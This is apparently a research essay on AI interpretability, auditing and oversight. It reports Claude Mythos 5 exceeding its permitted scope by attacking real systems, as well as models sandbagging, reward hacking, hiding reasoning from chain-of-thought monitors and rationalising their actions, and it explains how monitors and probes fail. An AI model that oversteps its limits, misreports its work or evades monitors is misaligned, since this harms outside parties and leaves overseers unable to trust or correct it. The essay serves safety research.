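A wider comparison, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), had favoured methods that work from outside the model. The researchers built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery of users or secret loyalty to a country. None of the models disclosed its behaviour when asked. The researchers gave an AI investigator different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation, so the investigator saw its behaviour in many more situations.

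*AuditBench* appeared three months before NLAs, so it doesn't show whether varied prompts would beat them. It does set a suitable standard, which is that an internal tool has to find something that better prompts would not have found with the same time and computing power.

DeepMind's team explained Gemini's apparent resistance to being shut down without examining the model's internals. The researchers could repeat the behaviour at will, and the model's output included its reasoning, so internal tools could have added little. Interpretability is more likely to help when a model's output includes no reason for its behaviour, or when investigators have grounds to doubt the stated reason.

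### The Mythos 5 incident

Investigators had such grounds in 2026, after Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 was asked to retrieve a secret from a fictional company and told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's live database.

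In July Anthropic reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the simulation. The evidence was that Claude had repeatedly written this in its reasoning. In September, after examining the incident in several other ways, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's statements alone.

| Method | Uses internals? | What it showed about Mythos 5 |
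|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | No | The model clearly labelled evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions |
| Showing the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, piece by piece | No | The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems |
| Asking about possible harm, with or without a promise of privacy | No | The model admitted possible harm 27% of the time in private and 13% otherwise |
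| Adding evidence that the internet was real, then rerunning the model | No | The model more often wrote that the target might be real, but was about as likely to act |
| NLA descriptions | Yes | In 44 of 234 actions that the model called simulated, the descriptions suggested a real environment |
| Template lens, which compares activations with those that usually precede a given word | Yes | Words of doubt registered at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in a comparison set |

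The strongest evidence came from experiments on inputs and outputs. The fresh copies showed that Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real system, and the reruns showed that recognising them more often wouldn't have stopped it. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet reliably kept the model from continuing by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

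Anthropic calls the internal evidence inconclusive on its own. The words of doubt were only slightly more common than in the comparison set, so about seven in ten of those readings would probably have occurred anyway. The NLA result is harder to dismiss, but the verbaliser began as a copy of a Claude model. If fresh copies of Mythos 5 could tell that the systems were real, the verbaliser might have too, and its descriptions would then reflect its own inference rather than a belief that Mythos 5 was hiding. Running the NLA on a similar task in a simulation that the model couldn't distinguish from the real internet would help show how often the NLA gives false positives.

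The company also looked for signs that models were making excuses. An unreleased research model had attacked outside systems in a similar test. When later asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers, but carried on with the task in 210 of those. The NLA consistently described the model as rationalising in 10 of the 210, and gave no reliable signal of this when the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. That comparison is weak evidence if it used only the other 15 answers, because a signal that appears in about 5% of answers would be absent from all 15 roughly half the time by chance.

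A deception probe might not have shown whether the model was lying in this case. Mythos 5 may have talked itself into believing that the internet was simulated, in which case it was reasoning badly rather than lying, and an accurate probe would not have flagged it. But the probe could also have failed to flag a real lie, and the two results would look the same. Probes also have to be very accurate to be useful on long tasks. The Mythos 5 transcript contains 1,881 actions, so a probe that wrongly flagged 1% of honest actions would raise about 19 false alarms if every action were honest.

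When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents, those that reviewed chains of thought after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that could block actions as they happened did catch the behaviour. A sufficiently reliable internal signal that the environment was real might have made the reviewing monitors more likely to flag the case.

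Anthropic's audit before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, although the company was already using interpretability in its audits. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Internal tools can only analyse what a model computes in the situations auditors give it, so auditors using those tools would have needed such an exercise too, unless the tools could detect the recklessness in easier tasks.

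### Two other investigations in 2026

In late July, Mythos 5 misbehaved again in tests at AISI. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute ran seven models 122 times with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. The models took nineteen actions beyond the permitted scope, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to the software project of a real developer unconnected to the test, and used fake accounts to press for its approval. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

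The institute's researchers were at first unsure when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). People hope interpretability will answer questions like this. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) approached it from outside the model, by recreating the test in simulation, reading the model's reasoning and asking it questions. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning calls the situation simulated. Evaluators can then act on a failure without first establishing what the model believed.

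Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5 in recreations of the incident. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised an evaluation. Internal methods could provide evidence that reading transcripts can't, because researchers could suppress the models' awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, and see whether the attacks return.

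Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test, whereas Mythos 5 used its belief that it was in a simulation to justify attacking. Suppressing a model's belief that it is in a test or simulation might therefore make it more dangerous in one situation and safer in another, so researchers have to measure the effect in each kind of test.

The published investigations of July's attack on Hugging Face relied on the agents' written reasoning and don't mention any examination of the agents' internals. They show that investigators can explain a serious incident without interpretability, but not whether interpretability would have added anything.

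### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose developers audit 1,000 models, of which 100 have a hidden flaw. The audit catches 80% of the flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, so it passes 20 flawed models and 855 sound ones. A model that passes has a 20 in 875 chance of being flawed, or 2.3%, compared with 10% before the audit.

If the audit really catches only 20% of flawed models, it passes 80 of them along with the same 855 sound ones. A model that passes then has an 80 in 935 chance of being flawed, or 8.6%.

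| Share of flawed models the audit catches | Flawed models among those that pass | Chance of a flaw after a clean result | Chance of a flaw after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 of 875 | 2.3% | 64% |
| 50% | 50 of 905 | 5.5% | 53% |
| 20% | 80 of 935 | 8.6% | 31% |
| 5% | 95 of 950 | 10% | 10% |

A developer who assumes the figure is 80% when it is actually 20% will underestimate the remaining risk almost fourfold. In the last row, the audit flags flawed and sound models equally often, so its result gives no information about whether a model is flawed.

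The value of internal methods depends on which flaws they catch. Suppose that behavioural tests catch 60 of the 100 flawed models and wrongly flag 3% of the sound ones. A model that passes then has a 4.4% chance of being flawed. Internal tools that catch 20 of the remaining 40, while wrongly flagging another 2% of sound models, reduce this to 2.3%. If the tools instead catch 50 flawed models that the behavioural tests already caught, the chance barely changes, at about 4.5%. A benchmark that reports only how many flaws a tool finds doesn't show whether behavioural tests had missed them.

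The detection rate matters because companies rely on clean results. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking its models have no severe and pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. One is the alignment assessment, and the others concern its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, and the training these models received. If the assessment detects less than Anthropic thinks, the company's conclusion has to rest more heavily on the other three.

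### Why planted flaws may be too easy to find

Most estimates of detection rates come from planted flaws, and the way researchers plant a flaw can leave clues. The model in the auditing game was trained on documents that named and explained its flaw. When researchers applied an NLA to that model, the descriptions sometimes named the fictional Oxford study. A flaw that develops by accident may have no such label. For example, if training accidentally rewards a coding model for hiding failed tests, the model may acquire the habit without any single concept that explains it.

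Sheshadri and colleagues found some evidence for this. Models that learned their hidden behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations. Stronger training against confessing made audits harder still. The detection rate for one kind of planted flaw may therefore not predict the rate for another kind well, let alone the rate for flaws that nobody planted.

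Planted flaws are also usually present throughout the audit, but Mythos 5's biased reasoning grew with the length of the task, so an auditor who asked only short questions might have missed it. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope immediately before a harmful action, the model stopped 90% of the time, compared with 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones in one respect, because researchers often train models to hide them, whereas a natural flaw may be obvious to anyone who tries the right task. Tests with planted flaws could therefore understate how well audits detect ordinary bad behaviour, though they probably overstate how well audits detect flaws that are rare or don't correspond to a clear concept.

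A more convincing test would use real failures that came to light only after an audit. Researchers could give the pre-release version of Mythos 5, and other models whose serious faults emerged later, to auditors who know nothing about the incidents. The auditors could be AI systems trained before the incidents happened. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a similar precaution by choosing an auditing agent that didn't know about the original auditing game.

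Half the auditors would have only black-box tools, and the other half would also have internal tools. Both groups would have the same total time and computing power, and would have to predict specific failures before seeing the situations that exposed them. The models tested should include some with no known serious fault, so that researchers can count false alarms, and the auditors shouldn't know how many of these there are.

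Ten past failures would be enough to tell a good audit from a poor one. An audit that detects 80% of flaws would find at least six of the ten about 97% of the time, and one that detects 20% would do so less than 1% of the time. Internal tools might make a smaller difference, closer to that between 60% and 80%. Telling those rates apart would take about 80 failures for each group of auditors. Researchers don't yet have that many serious failures, so they would have to include milder ones.

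Past failures are also a biased sample, because people noticed them through the model's behaviour. They would not include a model that has a hidden aim but has not yet had a reason to act on it. To estimate how often audits miss such a model, researchers would still have to train a hidden aim into one themselves, preferably through ordinary rewards and demonstrations rather than documents that describe the aim.

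## Whether written reasoning and internal signals stay reliable

Investigators learned why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face by reading what one of them had written. This required no new science, and getting the text took almost no extra effort because the agent had already produced it. If models' written reasoning keeps revealing their intentions until interpretability matures, interpretability research is less urgent. If powerful AI arrives at the end of 2027 and Amodei's scan arrives in April 2030, readable reasoning could make the 2.3-year gap much safer. If the reasoning stops being informative before the scan arrives, developers will have neither method for part of that time.

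### Why hard tasks push reasoning into text

Korbak and colleagues argued in July 2025 that models write down their reasoning partly because they have to. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed series of layers. Information from a later layer can get back to an earlier one only through the text, because each token the model writes then enters at the first layer. If a network has 100 layers and each step of a calculation takes five, it can do at most 20 steps in a row before it has to write down an intermediate result. A plan with hundreds of steps, each depending on the last, must therefore leave traces in the text, which people can usually read.

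Models also write down reasoning that they could have done silently. Some have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving. This happens because developers of reasoning models usually reward only the final result. A model may lose reward for admitting to cheating in its answer but not in its reasoning, so training doesn't remove the admission from the reasoning.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning is more reliable when the task requires the model to reason in writing, because a model that does so only out of habit can stop without losing any ability. Even when the task requires it, a model might write out the innocent part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part without writing it down. Some harmful actions also need very little reasoning. For example, an agent that controls a company's payments could send money to the wrong account in a single step.

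### OpenAI's measurements of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures monitorability by having Astra do a task and then testing whether a second model, the monitor, can identify what Astra did. The monitor might have to identify whether a hint changed Astra's answer, which steps Astra took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated. It sees the chain of thought, the actions, or both. Its score is the share of positive cases it correctly identifies multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly identifies. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating and doesn't flag 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0.

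When the monitor was given only the chain of thought, it usually scored lower on Astra than on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. In several tests, the gap largely closed when the two models' reasoning was equally long. It remained in a test where a patient's stated opinion could sway the answer to a health question. The opinion influenced Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

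The monitor scored higher on Astra when it saw only the actions. This offers limited reassurance, since in one test Astra did better than Sol only because it hid stolen figures less skilfully.

Astra can also do much more without writing anything. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long a person would need. For example, if the old limit had been three minutes, it would now be half an hour. Monitors of written reasoning could miss any harm a model can do within that limit.

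OpenAI also tested how well Astra can control what it writes while reasoning, since a model with such control could hide its intentions. Researchers gave it problems with added instructions, such as to avoid certain words. In one case, they asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then answered correctly.

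| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about its reasoning, when the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Share of deliberate mistakes that a chain-of-thought monitor caught, after researchers told the model to make them and avoid detection | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
| Solved a hard mathematics problem in secret while writing software | Never | Never |

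The second row comes from a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. A model that deliberately failed such a test without being caught could make its developers think it was safe to release. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing this.

These tests mostly measure what Astra can do when told to evade monitoring, but one also tested its behavior without that instruction. When researchers told it to attack a decoy system and didn't mention monitoring, a chain-of-thought monitor caught every successful attack. When they mentioned that such a monitor existed but didn't tell Astra to evade it, Astra wrote far less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks came with no written reasoning. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

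Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 also solves more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning. That weakens the argument that models need to write out their reasoning, though a model that doesn't need to may still do so. Two companies have seen this change, so it is less likely to be specific to one company's training.

But the decline may not follow capability closely. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Some of the apparently sudden decline may therefore be a problem that researchers have only recently started to measure.

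### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Korbak and colleagues warned that developers could lose the ability to monitor models through their written reasoning. With enough training that rewards only results, a model's reasoning might drift away from ordinary language. New kinds of network might reason for longer without writing anything down. Developers might also grade the reasoning itself, which would teach the model to write reasoning that looks good.

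Google found an example of the last problem in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run penalized reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. The penalty accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

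If the model took 1,000 shortcuts on some set of tasks at the start, and the 26% rise reflects an equal rise in their number, it would take 1,260 at the end. The shortcuts it didn't mention would have grown from 112 to about 459, while those it discussed would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Someone who judged the run by counting suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though the number of shortcuts had risen by about a quarter.

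Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty had no access to the reasoning. In that run, the model discussed hacking at about the same rate throughout. The penalty therefore probably caused the silence, although the size of the effect might differ in a larger run.

Other companies have made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward calculation. The error affected the original Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI also accidentally let some of its graders see the reasoning of recent models. The company presented evidence that this hadn't damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT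 during RL"* mostly agrees with its analysis. Exposure may do little harm if the graders rarely respond to what the reasoning contains, whereas the penalty in Google's run targeted the behaviour that a monitor would look for.

Training may make a model's written reasoning less reliable even when graders see only its answers. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports experiments that penalised small models for mentioning in their answers that they had cheated. The models also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning, which nobody had graded. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answers, so training that changes one can also change the other.

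Neither mistake seems to explain Astra. OpenAI is fairly confident that its training put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the network's design weren't responsible. Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, along with its ability to work without reasoning. If that ability is the cause, a company could avoid every known mistake and still lose monitorability by making its models more capable.

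### Evidence that reading the reasoning still works

Models still seem to need written reasoning for hard problems. In the third test in the table, OpenAI gave Astra software tasks along with secret mathematics problems whose answers it was supposed to hide in its code. The problems took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. It solved them, but a monitor that could see everything always noticed that it was working on them. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning it needs inside text about something else. For now, the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

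Astra's reasoning also remains informative when nobody asks the model to hide anything. The AI Security Institute examined a group of runs from simulated cybersecurity exercises in which Astra was especially likely to exceed its permitted scope. Astra often did exceed it, but it discussed the scope in its reasoning in every one of these runs, so a reader of the transcripts would have known that it had considered the limit.

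Developers may be able to restore some of the monitorability their models have lost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models explicitly to be monitorable worked whether or not their monitorability had declined. The paper distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the text lacks the information, people can't understand the text, or the monitor misreads it. It treats the first as the most serious, since a better monitor can't recover information the model never wrote. The paper leaves open how well the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

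This result is compatible with Google's. Whether training harms a signal depends partly on whether it rewards silence or disclosure. Penalizing a model for admitting to a shortcut rewards silence, while an objective based on how well a reader can predict the model's behaviour rewards disclosure.

### Interpretability as a test set

Internal signals could lose their value in the same way. In a footnote to his 2025 essay, Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the examples researchers keep out of training to see whether a model has learned something general. If they also trained on those examples, a high score might mean only that the model had learned them. By this analogy, developers should train models with ordinary alignment methods and use interpretability to check the result. If they also used interpretability in training, a model might learn to pass the check without being aligned.

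He concludes that developers should be very hesitant to train production models directly on features or circuits, because this destroys the independence of the signal. He also thinks they should avoid consulting the signal too many times during one production run, because each decision based on it passes a little information about the test into the training.

If a developer uses a scan to choose the best of 16 versions of a model, the choice passes on at most four bits of information from the scan, since four yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one of 16. If the scan contributes to the reward at each of 100,000 training steps, it can pass on far more, and every step can change the weights in ways that make the scan look clean.

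A clean scan means much less when a developer keeps modifying and rescanning a model until it passes, even if every scan is equally accurate. Suppose a training method always produces a deceptive model, and a scan misses such a model one time in five. A developer who scans once has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it. If the developer makes superficial changes after each failed scan and tries again, up to ten scans in total, the chance that one version passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, assuming the misses are independent.

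Amodei recognises that his plan to alternate scans with training loses some of this independence. His rule is therefore more a limit on using scans to guide training than a ban, and he doesn't say how many scans per training run are acceptable. The rule also applies only to production models, so researchers can still train on internal signals in experiments to find out what happens.

The comparison also applies to written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that when developers reward only results, training shapes the chain of thought much as it shapes activations, only through its contribution to the answer. Google's penalty in effect used a test set for training.

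### The case for training on internal signals

Some companies, including Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, use interpretability to guide training. The argument for this is that ordinary training rewards answers that look good, so a grader may reward a lie it fails to notice. Even when a grader knows an answer is false, it can't tell from the answer alone whether the model was mistaken or lying. If developers could use an internal signal to distinguish the two, they could reward honesty itself. They would also use their best knowledge of a fault to correct it, instead of saving that knowledge for testing the model.

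Korbak and colleagues partly agree. They think it plausible, though far from clear, that supervising a model's reasoning could substantially improve its alignment, and that a dramatic improvement might justify making the model slightly harder to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* offers some evidence that training on a monitoring signal can strengthen that signal, although the paper used written text rather than activations.

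Optimisation pressure can degrade internal monitors just as it can degrade written reasoning. Suppose a model lies in 10 of every 100 reports and a probe catches eight of the lies. Developers then train the model against the probe until the alarms stop. The model might now be much more honest, lying in only two reports, both of which the probe misses. Or it might still lie in all ten without triggering the probe. The developers would see no alarms either way, so they would need a check that had played no part in training to tell the difference.

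Developers could train on one internal signal and hold back another. This would work only if the two signals depend on sufficiently different patterns, since training against one probe might make a second probe that detects similar patterns less accurate. They could also use interpretability to find the cause of a fault and then change the training data. Anthropic traced a fault this way when descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations led it to training examples that mixed languages. Correcting such examples leaks much less information about the signal to the model than rewarding it for a clean reading, because the model never receives the reading as feedback.

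Both sides could therefore accept using interpretability to diagnose faults during development. They disagree about whether the benefit of rewarding a model directly on an internal signal is worth losing that signal as a check, and the answer may depend on the fault. If a model invents references, developers can train on an internal signal and still measure the result by looking the references up. They have no comparable way to verify that a model isn't hiding an aim, so an independent signal is much more valuable for that fault.

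### Which signal will last longer

Internal signals have the clear advantage that there will always be activations to examine, because a model can stop writing out its reasoning but can't solve a problem without computing something. However, people can see when a chain of thought is empty or garbled, whereas a probe that has stopped working detects nothing, just as a working probe would on an honest model. Internal tools also need to be rebuilt or rechecked when the model changes, while anyone who reads English can start reading a new model's reasoning immediately.

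Researchers could compare the reliability of written reasoning and internal signals by planting the same hidden behaviours in each new generation of models, including some that require long reasoning and some that require none. One monitor would read only the text and another only the activations. Researchers would set both to raise the same number of false alarms and use neither in training. If the text monitor caught 90, 75 and 55 of 100 behaviours over three generations while the internal monitor caught 50 each time, the internal signal would be more stable. However, developers who used the better monitor each time would still go from catching 90 behaviours to catching 55.

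Researchers could use measures that are easier to run to track the text between these tests. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate the reasoning's legibility (roughly, whether a person can follow it) and coverage (roughly, whether it includes what is needed to reach the answer). Falling scores would be a useful warning, but high scores would be less informative because a clear and complete justification can still be false, as with Astra's answers to patients.

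Developers also need to know which dangerous tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) makes this a condition for relying on such monitoring. If sabotage still requires thousands of tokens of reasoning that monitors can still read, the need for internal methods is less pressing than Astra's average scores suggest. But monitoring no longer protects against sabotage once a new model can carry it out without written reasoning, even if the model's reasoning on other tasks is accurate and complete.

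Tests of monitorability may become less trustworthy. When researchers told Astra to be less monitorable, its measured monitorability fell, so a model that recognised such a test might distort the result. Comparing a model's written reasoning with its activations on the same transcripts would help reveal this distortion. If the activations pointed to a plan missing from the written reasoning, and changing them changed what the model did, researchers would know that the written account was incomplete. They would need to look for such cases in ordinary work as well as in tests, since a model might write more openly in one than in the other.

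## What companies and governments have been asked to do

In April 2025 Amodei proposed three measures to help interpretability mature before powerful AI arrives. He asked researchers and companies to work more on it, governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, and democracies to restrict chip exports to China and use part of the resulting lead for safety. The first two have had some response, though neither the US government nor the EU makes companies look inside their models. The third depends on a slowdown that Amodei doubts will happen.

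### More research

More researchers would produce a reliable scan sooner, but the speedup would be smaller than the increase in their number. In Cotra's simple model of research, if labour and computing power matter equally and computing power stays fixed, doubling the number of researchers makes the work about 1.4 times as fast. Five years of work would then take about three and a half. Finishing in two years would require more than six times as many researchers, and new ones take time to train.

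Amodei particularly wanted more academics to join. He had heard that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected a popular interpretability workshop on what seemed to be a pretext, and he worried about "substantial cultural resistance" in universities. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, had already invited proposals in February 2025 for about $40 million of technical safety research, and several of its topics involved models' internals.

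The Trump administration called for similar research in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Breaking Defense reported that the plan justified this on military grounds, because engineers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan proposed a programme on interpretability, control and robustness to attack, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA and the National Science Foundation then set up AI Forge, which funds university research. They drew its research problems partly from a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies.

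DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the programme's first research agenda, uses the term interpretability broadly. One of its five interpretability challenges is to explain an agent's failures without seeing its internals, and another is to judge scientific work done by AI systems that surpass human experts. The other three are closer to what Amodei wanted: finding which internal mechanisms cause a decision, automating explanations, and tracing how agents plan and act. By November AI Forge had a second agenda with only two interpretability challenges, predicting failures and establishing their causes. The number fell partly because the challenge about scientific work had moved to a new category.

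Funding has been slow. In August 2026, 13 months after the Action Plan, the AI Forge website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. The programme limited first-round awards to $1.5 million each for 12 months of work, including overhead but not computing. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year with overhead, one award pays for five people. Ten awards for interpretability would therefore support about 50 people, similar to the 30 to 60 full-time staff who worked on the pragmatic approach in 2025. So a fairly small programme could matter a great deal to this field. But a project that started in January 2027 would produce its results at the end of that year, when powerful AI might already exist.

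AI Forge also expects researchers to release their results under permissive open-source licences, which is useful if companies keep more of their findings private. The wider outlook for public funding is mixed. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that total federal funding for science was due to fall in 2027. The $5 billion is for using AI in science, not for finding out how AI works.

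### Disclosure instead of compulsory scans

Amodei opposed a law that would make companies scan their models, "at least at this stage", because nobody knew what it should require. He preferred making companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. Companies could then learn from each other, and outsiders could see which were behaving more responsibly. He hoped this would start a "race to the top".

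Lawmakers have largely followed this approach. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. A developer might discover such deception through interpretability, but the law doesn't require developers to use it.

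Companies can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to give some independent evaluators access to their most capable models, including any chain of thought, but the code doesn't require them to scan activations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies four elements common to state and international rules of this kind: a safety framework, public disclosure of it, an assessment of dangerous capabilities, and measures to reduce the risk. A developer could satisfy all four with black-box methods.

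Anthropic publishes its old goals and explains each change, so readers can see that its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* has had no interpretability goal since the company retired the old one in October 2026. They can also learn from *Previous goals* that the company usually allows temporary internal use of a new model before its audit is complete. But Anthropic faced no consequences for dropping the goal, and the remaining roadmap doesn't commit it to any particular level of interpretability.

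Disclosure can also favor the company that reveals less about its tools. Suppose one developer writes that it examined its model's internals and found no sign of deception. Another writes that its tools found 12 of 40 planted flaws and raised three false alarms on 40 sound models. The first statement sounds more reassuring, but only the second lets readers judge the tools. A law could prevent this by requiring every developer to report the same test figures.

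The objection that rules would be premature applies to more than interpretability. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework whose most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on methods that don't exist yet. Someone who rejects compulsory scans for this reason should also doubt many compulsory behavioural tests. A law could avoid the problem by requiring companies to give qualified evaluators access to a model's activations and letting them choose the method, so that lawmakers wouldn't have to know what makes a good scan.

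A weak compulsory scan could do harm by giving false assurance. Suppose behavioural tests catch 60 of every 100 flawed models, and a scan catches 30% of flawed models, including 30% of those the tests miss. If companies add the scan to their tests, the number they miss falls from 40 to 28. If the law treats a clean scan as sufficient and companies drop the tests to save time, the number rises to 70. DARPA has a related worry that automated interpretability could produce fluent but wrong explanations, leading people to trust a system too much. Regulators could reduce both dangers by letting a scan that finds a flaw delay a release, but never accepting a clean scan in place of other tests.

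### What the bills in Congress would let evaluators see

In December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating advanced AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic had privately offered lawmakers its own draft, which Politico obtained. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises that draft.

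| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | How the government could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The regulator could refuse the approval that every advanced model would need |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but would set no binding safety standards |
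| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom companies could pay | The government could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

Hashim and colleagues don't say that any of the three bills would give evaluators the right to see a model's weights or activations. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act don't mention such a right either in their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), though they promise greater transparency and strong government oversight. Evaluators who worked inside a company would be better placed to get this access than those who tested its model over the internet, but they could still be limited to the model's public interface.

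The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit, noted in comments on a draft EU regulation that outside evaluators usually can't examine a model's activations or weights. It described a case in which evaluators could not have detected deliberate underperformance without seeing the model's internal reasoning. The AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a model by technical means that include its source code. Source code would show how a company trains and runs the model, but not what the weights have learned.

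Companies have legitimate reasons to protect their models. Don Beyer, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, told Bloomberg Government that a separate transparency bill shouldn't make companies give away their "secret sauce". However, an evaluator bound by confidentiality could study a model's activations without publishing them. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support deeper access for evaluators, including what access evaluators need and who should pay them. The White House has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The auditors' contracts will presumably determine what they can see.

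The SAFE AI Act would also take effect slowly. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, around the end of the period in which Anthropic has said powerful AI may be developed.

### Who would have to act on a finding

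Access is useful only if somebody has to respond to what the evaluators find. Suppose a scan flags a new coding model, raising the chance that it is deceptive from 10% to 63%, as in the earlier example. Most people would want to delay the release. But a probable tendency to deceive is not an imminent risk of 50 deaths, so under Anthropic's draft the evaluators might not have to report it and the government probably could not act on it. If the risk did qualify, the evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it.

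The July version of the FRONTIER Act came closer to covering this case. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. But deception in a test designed to elicit it would not count. The government could also "still only act on large events", so it might learn of the deception and have no power to stop the model.

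Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could withhold approval until the company explained the result. Interpretability tends to produce early, uncertain evidence about what a model might do, so it is more useful under a law that lets officials act on such evidence than under one that requires them to wait for a specific threat.

Without a new law, a company's executives decide whether to hold back. Companies sometimes do, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. But an executive would find it much easier to dismiss an alarm from a probe than an attack that had already happened, particularly in the week before a launch.

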